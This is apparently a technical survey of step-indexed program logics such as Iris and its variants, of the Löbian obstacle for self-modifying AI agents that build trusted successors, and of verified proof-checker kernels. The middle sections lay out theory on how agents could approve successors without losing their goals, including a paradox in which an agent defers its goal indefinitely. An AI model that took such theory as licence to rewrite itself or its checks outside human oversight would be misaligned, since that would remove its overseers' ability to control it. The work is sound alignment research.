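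For the queue, we add a persistent receipt for n to the predicate for a queue with n elements. With this receipt, a single step can remove n + 1 laters, enough to reach the tail. Adding the element takes at least one step, so we can also raise the receipt to n + 1. Joining queues of lengths m and n requires additive receipts, because the result needs a receipt for m + n. Joining them takes only a few steps, and persistent receipts would give only the larger of m and n.

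### The physical-step modality

These additions complicated the definition of wp, which had to include a step count and a varying number of laters. Different projects counted steps in incompatible ways, so they couldn't easily share libraries. Somers and colleagues put the counting inside a new physical-step modality. Applied to P, it means that P holds after the next program step, just as ▷P means that P holds after the next logical step. The definition of wp uses this modality once for each program step and no longer includes the count.

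The modality supports both kinds of receipt, several credits per step, and "investing", a technique from Perennial that exchanges one receipt at the start of a step for ten at the end. Users can choose how fast the supply of receipts grows for each module of a proof, and the framework computes a rate fast enough for all of them.

Two rules from earlier work looked incompatible because together they turn an additive receipt for n into a persistent receipt for 2n. The first rule creates a persistent receipt for n from an additive receipt for n without using up the additive one. The second adds an additive receipt to a persistent one. Somers and colleagues make both rules sound by recording additive and persistent receipts in separate accounts and adding to both accounts whenever new receipts are issued.

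Adopting the new modality also simplified RefinedRust, which had needed two versions of the rule for each primitive operation, one with time receipts and one without, and now needs only one. Trillium had been incompatible with later credits. Somers and colleagues found a way to add them while converting Trillium to the new modality, though they say this would also have been possible without the modality.

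The new system has two limitations. First, its weakest precondition (wp) is slightly weaker than the old one, so proofs that start from a wp may need changes. Keeping the old wp avoids this but makes some of the new rules less useful. Second, two physical-step modalities in a row can't be merged into one. Perennial's similar modality allowed this in exchange for a receipt, but it didn't produce new receipts. In the new system, such a rule would let a proof remove any number of laters in one step, which is unsound.

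### Why termination is harder

None of these techniques proves that a program terminates. Let twp e {Φ} be the total version of the weakest precondition, which says that e terminates without crashing and that its result satisfies Φ. Matsushita shows what would happen if a program step could remove a later here too. We would have the rule

▷twp e′ {Φ} ⊢ twp e {Φ}

whenever e takes a pure step to e′. The function spin steps to itself, so ▷twp (spin) {False} would imply twp (spin) {False}. Löb induction would then prove that spin terminates. Producing a later credit at each step would lead to the same false conclusion, because the proof could spend the credit on the assumption from Löb induction.

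Iris therefore defines twp as a least fixed point without any ▷. A user can prove that a loop counting a cell down from n to 0 terminates by using ordinary induction on n in Rocq. This works well unless the program uses nested invariants. In the earlier example of a cell r that points to a shared boolean, reading r leaves the inner invariant under a ▷, and no program step in twp removes that ▷.

One alternative is to prove that a program finishes within a stated number of steps. This is a safety property, since a run that exceeds the bound does so at a specific step. But Matsushita and Tsukada point out that some terminating programs have no such bound. For example, a program might count down from a number it copies from a shared cell, where other threads may have stored an arbitrarily large number.

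### Counting with ordinals

Spies, Gäher and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to using natural numbers as stages. Termination means that there is an n such that the program finishes within n steps. Iris can prove a claim of this form without being able to prove it for any particular n, as with "there is an n such that ▷ⁿFalse".

The logic Transfinite Iris uses ordinals as stages. The ordinals extend the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, which is larger than all of them, then ω + 1, and so on. ▷P now holds at a stage if P holds at every smaller stage. No sequence of ordinals descends forever, so Löb induction remains sound.

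The extra stages give Transfinite Iris the existential property, which means that if "there is an n such that Pₙ" is provable, then some particular Pₙ is valid. Suppose that none of the propositions P₀, P₁, P₂, … is valid. Each of them fails at some stage and, by downward closure, at all larger stages. If the stages are natural numbers, there may be no stage at which all of them fail. With enough ordinals there always is one, and the existence claim fails there, so it can't be proved. For example, ▷ⁿFalse holds only at stages below n, so "there is an n such that ▷ⁿFalse" fails at stage ω.

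The existential property lets Transfinite Iris prove that a program terminates, or that it terminates whenever a simpler reference program does. Proofs of termination use a budget that may be an infinite ordinal. A program that picks an arbitrary natural number and counts down from it can start with a budget of about ω, then exchange it for a finite budget once it has picked the number. A single step can also remove any finite number of laters, so users don't need time receipts.

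In return, Transfinite Iris loses two rules of ordinary Iris:

- ▷(there is an x such that P(x)) implies that there is an x such that ▷P(x).
- ▷(P ∗ Q) implies ▷P ∗ ▷Q.

The first rule is incompatible with having both Löb induction and the existential property. Ordinary Iris uses this rule to prove "there is an n such that ▷ⁿFalse". If Transfinite Iris had the rule, it would prove the same statement, and the existential property would make ▷ⁿFalse valid for a particular n, although it fails at stage n. The second rule fails for a similar reason. P ∗ Q means that a resource can be divided between P and Q, and each stage may require a different division.

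The spin lock proof used both rules as soon as it opened the invariant. Somers and colleagues say that Iris projects commonly rely on these rules, including all the projects to which they added their modality, and that this is why Transfinite Iris has seen little use. Matsushita and Tsukada add that RustBelt's proof that Rust's type system is safe would no longer work in Transfinite Iris. They also find managing ordinal budgets inside the logic less natural than using induction in Rocq.

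### Sharing without a later

Matsushita and Tsukada keep natural numbers as stages, but in Nola, their library for Iris, an invariant stores a formula, which is a syntax tree, instead of a proposition. The user chooses a data type of formulas and defines a function that interprets each formula as an Iris proposition. Opening an invariant for a formula F then gives the interpretation of F, without a ▷.

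This breaks the circle because one can say what it means for an invariant to store F without knowing how to interpret F. One first defines the data type of formulas, then the proposition "there is an invariant for F", and finally the interpretation function. Formulas can therefore describe invariants, including invariants inside invariants. In the example of the cell that points to a shared boolean, no ▷ remains at either level, so a user can verify termination by induction in Rocq.

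However, the user can't write a formula for "this function terminates when called". Its interpretation would be a twp, whose meaning depends on what the program may get by opening invariants. That depends on the interpretation of every formula, including this one, so the definition would be circular. This restriction rules out the invariant J in Landin's knot. Nola also excludes updates to a proof's records and unrestricted statements about all formulas. A user can still store any of these under a ▷, as in ordinary Iris.

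Another option is to divide the formulas into levels. A formula at level 1 can express that a function terminates, provided that it relies only on invariants for formulas at level 0. Landin's knot remains impossible, because the function in r relies on the invariant that describes that function.

Matsushita and Tsukada use Nola in a prototype called RustHalt, which proves that Rust programs terminate with correct results. They had not yet redone all the rules of the earlier system it builds on. Nola's termination proofs also have to hold regardless of which thread runs next, so every thread must terminate even if no other thread ever runs again. A thread waiting for a spin lock doesn't meet this condition, because it waits forever if the lock's holder never runs.

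Somers and colleagues object that storing syntax loses some of what Iris gains by letting invariants contain any proposition. Their example is Iris's encoding of specifications for complex operations that appear to happen in a single instant. They add that a Nola user who falls back on ▷ for such cases again faces the problem of removing several laters. So far, the choice has mostly depended on the goal. Projects that verify safety keep the later and use credits or receipts, while those that verify termination have more reason to accept limits on what they can share.

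VeriFast, a verification tool for concurrent programs, has long avoided the later modality by letting users pass around pieces of code that exist only for the proof. *VeriFast's separation logic* (Jacobs 2025) gives the first soundness proof for this part of the tool's logic. The anonymous draft *Lawyer* presents a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate under fair scheduling, where every thread keeps getting turns. It uses obligations, which are things a thread must eventually do, such as releasing a lock. According to the draft, earlier attempts to verify such properties in logics like Iris either could not combine the specifications of separate modules or were far too complex to check in a proof assistant.

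## The Löbian obstacle for agents that trust themselves

An artificial agent that relies on proofs it hasn't read needs to get from □P to P, much as users of Iris look for ways to get from ▷P to P. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft hosted by MIRI. They asked how an agent could build a slightly better version of itself, which builds a better version in turn, without any of them losing the original goal, and they called this tiling. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent in a purely logical setting can trust its descendants if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

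### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the 2013 model has a goal G and reasons in a theory T that is at least as strong as PA. It performs an action only if T proves that the action either achieves G or changes nothing important. (From here on, "achieves G" covers both cases.) One possible action is for this agent, the parent, to build another agent, the successor.

The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory T, and the parent can read its code. Let S(b) be the sentence "if the successor performs b, this achieves G". The parent reasons as follows.

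1. The code shows that, for every action b, the successor performs b only if □S(b).
2. To be allowed to build the successor, the parent must prove that every action the successor performs achieves G.
3. Line 1 gives □S(b) for each action the successor performs, and line 2 requires S(b). The parent therefore needs □S(b) → S(b) for every b.

Line 3 is the reflection principle for the sentences S(b). If the parent knew which action the successor would choose, it could try to prove S(b) for that action without using reflection. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out as a general method, because a parent that can predict every action of its successor has not built anything smarter than itself. The parent can check that the successor's motors move only after the successor finds a valid proof, but the parent must reason about the resulting actions in general terms.

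Now suppose that T does prove □S(b) → S(b) for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves S(b) for every b, so the parent has "proved" that anything the successor might do achieves G, including disastrous actions. If we give T the reflection principle for all sentences, the case P = ⊥ makes T inconsistent. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself. It is a different problem from the existence of safe actions that T cannot prove safe, since an agent could do without some of those.

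### Trusting a proof without reading it

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that the difficulty arises even when the second agent never acts. Suppose a machine may take an action once it has verified a sentence A, and it builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows □A, but it cannot conclude A until it has checked the assistant's proof line by line. The same problem arises if the machine finds a short argument that A has a proof, but that proof is too long to write out.

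These two cases have an easy remedy: let □A license whatever A licenses. Weaver gives two more cases that this does not fix.

- The machine proves that A(n) is provable for every number n, but it needs "for every n, A(n)".
- The machine proves "A or □A". Either half would license the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either half separately.

No consistent theory that includes PA can always make the inference in the first case. Let T be such a theory, and let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every A(n) is provable in T, because either n codes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or n does code one, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "for every n, A(n)" means that T is consistent, so T cannot prove it.

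It also doesn't help to define acceptable actions recursively, so that b is acceptable if b is safe or if T proves that b is acceptable. This definition, which produces a variant of Henkin's sentence, immediately gives "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, every action is then acceptable, even without a proof that it is safe.

### Theories that trust other theories

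T cannot prove its own reflection principle, but a stronger theory can prove it for T. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next agent to use. We can start with a theory that contains every Tₙ, but the first agent must then pick a particular n for its successor, so the chain is still finite. Such chains end because no sequence of ordinals descends forever, which is also why Löb induction is sound in Transfinite Iris.

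Each generation can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones according to fixed rules, and every strategy eventually wins. PA can prove this for each fixed height of hydra, but not for all heights. PA with the reflection principle for PA can prove the general statement, because PA proves that each instance has a proof in PA. This uses reflection for sentences with a variable, as line 3 above does. A successor that uses only PA can no longer prove the general statement.

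An alternative is an infinite sequence of theories of the same strength, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which each has the reflection principle for the next. As it stands, this is inconsistent. The theories are all alike, so raising every index by 1 turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁. U₀ can therefore prove that U₁ proves whatever U₀ proves. Together with the reflection principle for U₁, this gives U₀ its own reflection principle, which by Löb's theorem no consistent theory of this kind can have.

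Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this step by adding a condition. The axioms of Uₙ now say:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Uₙ₊₁ proves P, then P).

ZF, the standard set theory, is much stronger than PA. For each particular n, PA can prove the condition by calculation, so each theory can trust the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. U₀ can therefore no longer raise the indices of its proofs without limit. The theories are consistent, and an agent using any one of them can approve a successor that uses an equally strong theory.

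However, U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If the condition held for every n, U₀ could shift its proofs again and would be inconsistent, so U₀ proves that the condition fails for some n. Hardly any mathematician believes that ZF is inconsistent, and an agent with such an axiom system has at least one false belief built in. The agent can also put off its goal forever. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. The agent can prove that its successor will make this happen, so it may build the successor and not press the button itself. If every successor does the same, nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox.

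### Parametric polymorphism

The other construction in the 2013 paper uses a single theory, Tκ. It adds to T a constant κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory does not specify, and for each sentence φ an axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ\κ−1]).

Here □ means provability in Tκ itself, and φ[κ\κ−1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. Given a proof of φ, the agent can therefore infer φ[κ\κ−1], provided that κ is not 0.

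Assuming that the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers, we can show that Tκ is consistent by finding values of κ that make its axioms true. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose the axioms hold when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the formula φ[κ\κ−1] has the same truth value as φ has when κ is n, so it is true whenever Tκ proves φ, and the axioms hold. By induction, they hold for every value of κ. The constant behaves much like the number of remaining steps in a step-indexed logic.

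Tκ must not be able to prove that κ is positive. When φ is ⊥, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → ¬□⊥. If Tκ proved κ > 0, it would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

The drop from κ to κ − 1 also affects the goal. Suppose each agent's goal is for the world to stay safe for κ steps from the moment the agent acts. The parent acts at time t and the successor at time t + 1.

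1. The successor acts only on a proof that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from time t + 1.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the parent conclude that the successor's action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps from time t + 1.
3. The parent checks for itself that the step from t to t + 1 is safe. Together with line 2, this gives κ steps of safety from time t.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, because the goal covers no steps.

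The parent has now met the standard that its successor must meet, using the same theory. The successor can approve another agent in the same way, so the chain need not end. The agents' conclusion holds for every value of κ, so from outside we can conclude, as the agents cannot, that the world stays safe for any number of steps.

The agent's goal, though, is now safety for κ steps rather than for all time. As far as it can tell, later agents may be inconsistent after that, but it does not object because its goal doesn't cover anything after step κ. It is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that really believed Tκ. The method also requires goals that can be divided into time steps, which rules out "somebody eventually presses the button." Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer both constructions as technical results, not as theories a real agent should believe.

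### Assertibility instead of truth

Weaver changes the standard for action. He adds a predicate to arithmetic, here written W, where W(P) says that P is assertible, meaning that someone has a perfect rational justification for it. This is meant to capture proof in the informal sense, so W need not refer to any one formal system. Its main axioms are:

- P → W(P), which Weaver calls capture.
- W(P → Q) → (W(P) → W(Q)).
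- W(P or Q) is equivalent to "W(P) or W(Q)", and W commutes in the same way with "and" and "for every n".

He leaves out W(P) → P, which he calls release, because accepting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including those that use release. He also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain W. The last axiom is that all the others are assertible.

The resulting system proves that each of its theorems is assertible:

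□P → W(P), for every sentence P.

The argument goes through a formal proof line by line. The axioms are assertible, and modus ponens preserves assertibility because W distributes over implication. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it does not prove that it is consistent.

Weaver then gives the machine a new rule that whenever A licenses an action, W(A) does too. This covers all four of his cases. The machine derives W(A) from □A. If A(n) is provable for every n, then W(A(n)) holds for every n, so W(for every n, A(n)) also holds. The machine derives "W(A) or W(A)" from "A or □A", since capture turns A into W(A).

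Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never derives W(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A, however many times W is repeated. This is a reason to think it safe to act on W(A), but it comes from outside the system. Consistency alone would not be enough. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the system built on it proves W(0 = 1).

Capture, P → W(P), has the same form as P → ▷P. Since W also satisfies Löb's three conditions, it obeys the strong Löb axiom, as the later modality does. The system therefore proves ¬¬W(⊥), which refutes the claim that no contradiction is assertible. It would also prove W(⊥) if its logic were classical rather than intuitionistic. An agent in this system can act on assertible sentences, but it can't prove that assertible sentences are true.

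None of this yet allows the second agent to act for itself. Weaver's simplest suggestion is that the second agent only prove theorems while the first decides what to do. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean protecting some parts of the code from changes. If the second agent has to act, Weaver weakens the standard for acting further. The first agent, M₁, may act if it proves that the action leads to W applied κ₁ times to G. The same rule applies to its successor, M₂, with κ₂ in place of κ₁, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

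1. M₂ performs b only if it has a proof of "if M₂ does b, then W applied κ₂ times to G".
2. The statement in that proof is assertible, because every theorem is.
3. If M₂ does b, it is assertible that M₂ does b, by capture. Distribution then gives W applied κ₂ + 1 times to G, which is the standard for M₁.

M₁ may therefore build M₂, provided it can also show that M₂ will do something. To continue the chain we need κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1 and so on. No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, since the values would have to descend forever. But any finite collection of the equations has a solution, so adding them all to a consistent theory creates no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the solution is "nonstandard". He doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed. He assumes without proof that his result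 about false sentences carries over to the enlarged system.

### Giving up positive introspection

Logicians also describe agents with modal logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that most of these logics fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Such sentences and the three derivability conditions are enough to prove Löb's theorem. In these logics, the first condition is that an agent knows or believes every theorem, and the third, called positive introspection, is that if the agent knows P, it knows that it knows P.

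The problem arises in the standard logic of belief, which has an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction, ¬B⊥. Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts the axiom, as in a system that proves its own consistency. The standard logics of knowledge fail more directly, because they have KP → P for every P.

Ahrenbach keeps the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but replaces positive introspection with weaker principles. One is that an agent believes P only if it does not believe that it fails to know P. The derivation of Löb's theorem then no longer works, and he gives a small model in which Löb's formula fails for belief.

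But this does not rescue the knowledge operator. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬KL, "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so the agent does not know L. Hence ¬KL.
2. This is equivalent to L, so L is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so KL, which contradicts line 1.

The argument is the paradox of the Knower, and it does not use positive introspection. To keep the axiom KP → P together with the rule about theorems, Ahrenbach would have to exclude the self-referential sentences that he wants his agents to handle. He justifies including them by citing common knowledge, which game theorists define by a self-referential equivalence: P is common knowledge if P holds and everybody knows that P is common knowledge. That definition is harmless because, unlike L, it does not refer to itself under a negation.

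Belief in Ahrenbach's logics lacks the axiom BP → P, so the three-line argument does not apply to it. Without that axiom, these logics do not help the parent, which needs to infer S(b) from "the successor has proved S(b)". Giving up positive introspection would also be odd for an agent that acts on formal proofs, since it can always check a proof it has found.

### Trust held outside the logic

Some critics deny that there is an obstacle. They argue that anyone who uses a logic L to make decisions already assumes that L is sound. This assumption is about how L's formulas relate to the world, so it is not a formula of L, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that makes this assumption can accept a proof in L from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power, for the same reason that it accepts its own proofs.

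Assuming that L is sound matters only if the assumption affects what the agent does. If the agent uses it in its reasoning, the agent is in effect reasoning in a stronger logic L′, which consists of L and that assumption. L′ proves that L is sound but does not prove that L′ is sound. The agent can therefore approve agents that use only L, but not agents that also assume L is sound, which include itself.

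Defenders of the objection answer that both agents could make the assumption but accept only proofs in L. This works for a subordinate that only proves theorems, much like Weaver's rule that □A licenses what A licenses. It fails for a chain of builders because the parent approves its successor by an argument in L′. If the successor may act only on proofs in L, it cannot approve its own successor in the same way. If it may act on arguments in L′, the parent has not shown that the successor is safe. The outside assumption therefore gives a descending sequence with only one step.

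### Proofs of limited length

Real agents can't search for arbitrarily long proofs, and the obstacle partly disappears when we fix a limit on proof length. T can prove "if P has a proof of at most a thousand symbols, then P" by checking every string up to that length. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P. If none is, T can prove that, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit, and a parent that checks them all has examined everything its successor could prove.

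Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that using a general argument to avoid this search runs into a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His theorem concerns statements P(k) that depend on a number k, and a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose T proves, for all large k, that if P(k) has a proof within the limit, then P(k) is true. Then T proves P(k) for all large k. A parent that trusts short proofs because of a general argument therefore faces the same obstacle as one that trusts all proofs.

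Critch used the theorem to construct programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while searching only for proofs of limited length, which is a bounded form of FairBot's cooperation. Earlier programs cooperated by checking that the opponent's code was identical to their own, which fails if the two differ in any detail. Ahrenbach sees Critch's work as an approach that uses Löb's theorem, while his own logics avoid it. He adds that Critch's agents operate in a world of mathematical knowledge and do not resemble people who deal with an external world.

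### From proof to expectation

People usually act on somebody else's reasoning if they judge it likely enough to be sound, and they rarely demand a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed theories that assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities, which allow a weaker form of self-trust, but they had no design for an agent that uses such a theory. Later work at MIRI produced logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal system and revise those probabilities as they find proofs.

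Abram Demski's project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, restates the problem without mentioning proofs. A set of properties tiles if, whenever both predecessor and successor have them, any self-modification leaves them unchanged. He also asks more broadly when one intelligence can trust another.

For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the basic argument for tiling starts with an observation o that the agent may later make. Let V(a) be the utility the agent now expects if its response to o is a. It can leave the response to its future self or modify itself now to respond differently. If it expects its future self to choose a response with the highest V, leaving the choice open is worth the maximum of V. No modification that merely fixes a different response can be worth more, so the agent has no reason to make one.

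An agent's expectation about its future self is a form of trust, and the tiling result that Demski and colleagues proved in 2025 explicitly assumes it. Their fifth assumption is that the agent correctly anticipates the maximizing choice its future self will make. A logical agent would have had to prove a reflection principle instead. Because the theorem assumes that the agent's expectations are right, it does not run into Löb's theorem, but it also does not explain how an agent could come to have such expectations.

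A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that is only approximately right. It relaxes the fifth assumption to allow an error of size ε, where ε = 0 gives the original assumption. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so the error carries through to the result without growing. No self-modifying action is then preferable by more than ε.

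An agent with a fixed error may still make a modification that looks better by less than ε. To rule this out in the long run, the error has to shrink towards zero with learning, uniformly over all the modifications the agent could make. The follow-up states this as a requirement on learning. A bound that held only for an unmodified agent's observations would not be enough, because the agent has to compare those with what it would observe after modifying itself.

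## What verification practice shows about the obstacle

Iris users routinely apply a rule of Löb's form to recursive programs, and it makes their work easier. One might conclude that the Löbian obstacle is mild, and that designers of self-trusting agents only need to learn what verification engineers already know.

An obvious objection is that the daily use of Löb's rule in program verification is not an example of a system that trusts itself. The formula ▷P is a claim about what holds after a program's next step, and it has nothing to do with proofs. A user who verifies a loop by Löb induction never relies, inside the proof, on the soundness of Iris.

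As a defender of the argument can point out, engineers verify large programs even though neither ▷P → P nor □P → P is available for every P. Iris users manage this because they have other ways to remove a ▷, mainly program steps and credits. The counterpart for □ is to obtain the proof and check it line by line, which yields P without a reflection principle. A parent can't do this with proofs that its successor hasn't found yet. How far verification methods help therefore depends on what the parent knows about its successor in advance, and we can study this with small programs.

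### A successor produced by a known rule

We model an agent as a loop that replaces part of itself on every round. A worker is a function that returns an action when called. The command `act` carries out a safe action but gets stuck on an unsafe one, as a program does on a failed assertion. A program that never gets stuck therefore performs only safe actions.

In the simplest case, a known rule generates each worker from its version number:

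```
agent n = act (worker n); agent (n + 1)
```

Here worker n calls the nth version. To prove wp (agent n) {True} for every n, we use Löb induction, which lets us assume this statement under a ▷. The call to agent removes the ▷. We then show that worker n returns a safe action for every n and apply the assumption to agent (n + 1), so one finite proof covers an infinite sequence of replacements.

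The proof requires us to know the rule that generates the workers, but not to predict what any worker will do. For example, worker n might search through n million plans and return the best one that passes a fixed safety test, and we would only have to verify the test.

An invariant lets us relax this a little. We can keep the current worker in a shared memory cell whose invariant says that it always contains a function that returns only safe actions. Other threads may replace the function while the loop runs. This resembles Landin's knot, but the invariant describes safety instead of termination, so a program step may remove the ▷ we get when we open it. The loop's proof doesn't depend on where the function came from, but any code that writes to the cell needs an Iris proof that the new function returns only safe actions.

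In these examples, no version relies on another version's reasoning. The workers prove nothing, and the person using Iris does all the proving.

### A successor with a proof in a weaker logic

We now allow the new worker to come from anywhere, as long as it comes with a proof. We call a worker good if it never gets stuck and returns only safe actions.

```
guard w =
  act (w ());
  let (v, p) = receive () in
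  if check v p then guard v else guard w
```

The function receive returns a candidate v and a supposed proof p, perhaps written by the current worker. The function check is a proof checker for some logic L and should accept only if p is a correct proof in L that v is good. We assume neither function gets stuck.

We, the verifiers, reason in a logic M, and we want to show that guard w never gets stuck if w is good. Löb induction again gives us the statement for the recursive calls. If check rejects the candidate, we apply the assumption to w, which we know is good. If check accepts, we need to know that v is good, and this takes two facts:

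1. If check accepts v and p, then p is a correct proof in L that v is good.
2. If L proves that v is good, then v is good.

The first fact is a claim about a program, and ordinary verification can establish it. The second is the reflection principle for L, which M can prove if it is strong enough. For example, if L is PA, M can be PA plus the reflection principle for PA. A finite proof in M then covers an endless series of workers nobody has seen, some of which may be far cleverer than we are. This is real delegation, because we accept each worker on the grounds that a proof exists, without ever reading its proof.

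In return, guard itself must stay fixed. A proof in L covers one worker's actions. If a worker proposed to replace guard too, with a new loop that had its own copy of check, approving the loop in the same way would require a proof in L of fact 2 about L itself. Löb's theorem rules this out if L is consistent. Weaver's suggestion to protect part of a machine's code from changes leads to the same arrangement. Unlike the sequence of agents that use T₁₀, T₉, T₈ and so on, the series of workers need not end, because every worker's proof is in the same L and only guard depends on M.

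The adequacy theorem for Iris has a similar structure. Rocq is the outer logic and establishes that what Iris proves about a program is true of its runs.

### A successor with a proof in the same logic

Finally, suppose that check accepts proofs in M, the logic in which we verify guard. Fact 1 is no harder to prove than before, since M can describe its own proof rules and verify a program that applies them. Fact 2 now says that for every v, if M proves that v is good, then v is good.

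A consistent M cannot prove this. If it did, then by Löb's theorem, as in the 2013 model, it would also prove that every worker is good, even one that always returns an unsafe action, and M can refute that.

Löb induction doesn't help here, because we have already used it to get guard's specification for the recursive calls. We still need a fact about proofs in M. Although a program step can turn ▷P into P, no number of steps lets us infer P from "M proves P".

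The obstacle is therefore narrow, but it remains. M can prove that a successor's checker follows M's rules, but not that everything provable by those rules is true. The way engineers use Löb's rule does not help prove that second claim, so what they do when they need the claim is a better test of the argument.

### What verified proof checkers assume

Every proof assistant contains a checker, usually a small part of the program called the kernel. A bug in the checker can make the proof assistant accept a false theorem. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues report in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2024) that users have found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Several projects have tried to verify kernels, and each had to decide how to handle fact 2.

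HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about all functions and all properties of objects. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison used HOL Light to verify something close to its own kernel. He proved two consistency results:

- HOL with an additional axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

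Both results are proved in a stronger logic than the one they are about. Harrison argues that such results are not pointless, because almost all known bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables and produced a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. A proof about the weaker logic therefore covers most of the mistakes that programmers actually make. He also admits that a bug in HOL Light could invalidate the correctness results.

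Harrison's version left out the rules for making definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added them in *HOL with Definitions* and verified an implementation in the programming language CakeML. *Candle* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to a complete clone of HOL Light, down to the machine code. It proves that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. A valid sentence is true in every model, so if HOL had no models, even a contradiction would be valid. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that it has a model. Concluding that Candle will never export a contradiction therefore also requires assuming that enough sets exist to build one.

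Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made such an assumption explicit in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Fallenstein also devised the construction with the constant κ. Their work gives HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic, a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". At first sight, Löb's theorem should forbid this. The construction keeps two copies of the logic apart:

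1. The outer copy assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinite size so great that the sets below it form a model of ordinary set theory.
2. With this assumption, the outer copy builds a model of the inner copy.
3. By the soundness theorem for HOL, whatever the inner copy proves is true in that model.
4. For the sentence φ in question, the system also shows that φ has the same meaning in the model as it has outside. So φ holds.

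Only the outer copy assumes the large cardinal, so its logic is stronger than the inner copy's. An agent could use the principle to trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, but not one that also assumes the large cardinal.

The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, verifies a type checker for Rocq inside Rocq. *Coq Coq Correct!* presents a checker and proves it correct relative to a formal specification of Rocq's type theory, taking part of the theory's metatheory as axioms. The most important axiom is strong normalization, which states that every computation on a well-typed program ends. It implies consistency, because a program of the empty type would have to compute to a final value, and the empty type has none. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq cannot prove strong normalization for its whole type theory. Rocq with this axiom is in effect a stronger logic than the one the checker implements.

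Lean can't follow the same route because its type theory lacks strong normalization, which means some well-typed terms compute forever. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that gets around this with a limit of 1,000 on certain nested calls. The checker reports an error if it reaches the limit, so the limit may cause it to reject a correct proof but never to accept a wrong one. It checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel.

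Lean4Lean's correctness proof was far from finished in 2024. It depended partly on the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's own rules. Carneiro had published a proof of this claim in 2019, then found an error in one of its lemmas and downgraded the claim to a conjecture. An earlier proof that Lean is consistent did not depend on this claim. It assumed standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, a kind of large cardinal. Lean 4 has since added features that the earlier proof does not cover. The project aims for a new consistency proof from similar assumptions, since Lean cannot prove its own consistency without them.

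*Self-Certification* describes a type checker for the language F\* that is written in F\* and run on its own code. The checker produces a record showing that the code satisfies its specification. But Coq then checks this record, using a Coq proof about the rules of F\*, so another system makes the final check.

All these projects leave some assumption to human judgment. Engineers accept this partly because such assumptions haven't caused their problems. The bugs in Rocq and Lean came from complicated kernel features, so they concern fact 1, which a system can prove about its own checker. If the same holds for artificial agents, Löb's theorem affects only a small part of the risk in approving a successor. But engineers can accept an unproved assumption about a logic because they don't have to reason within that logic. An agent that reasons with the assumption again faces the question of whether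 to trust a successor that does the same.

### The constant κ as a step index

The theory Tκ, which lets an agent trust a successor that uses the same theory, handles this question by counting down, much like a step-indexed logic. The comparison below is an inference from the two definitions, not a published result.

| | Step-indexed logic | Tκ |
|---|---|---|
| The number | steps still available | κ |
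| What lowers it by 1 | passing under a ▷ | relying on a proof |
| What happens at 0 | ▷P holds for every P | the trust axiom requires nothing |
| "The number is above 0" | ¬▷⊥ | κ > 0 |

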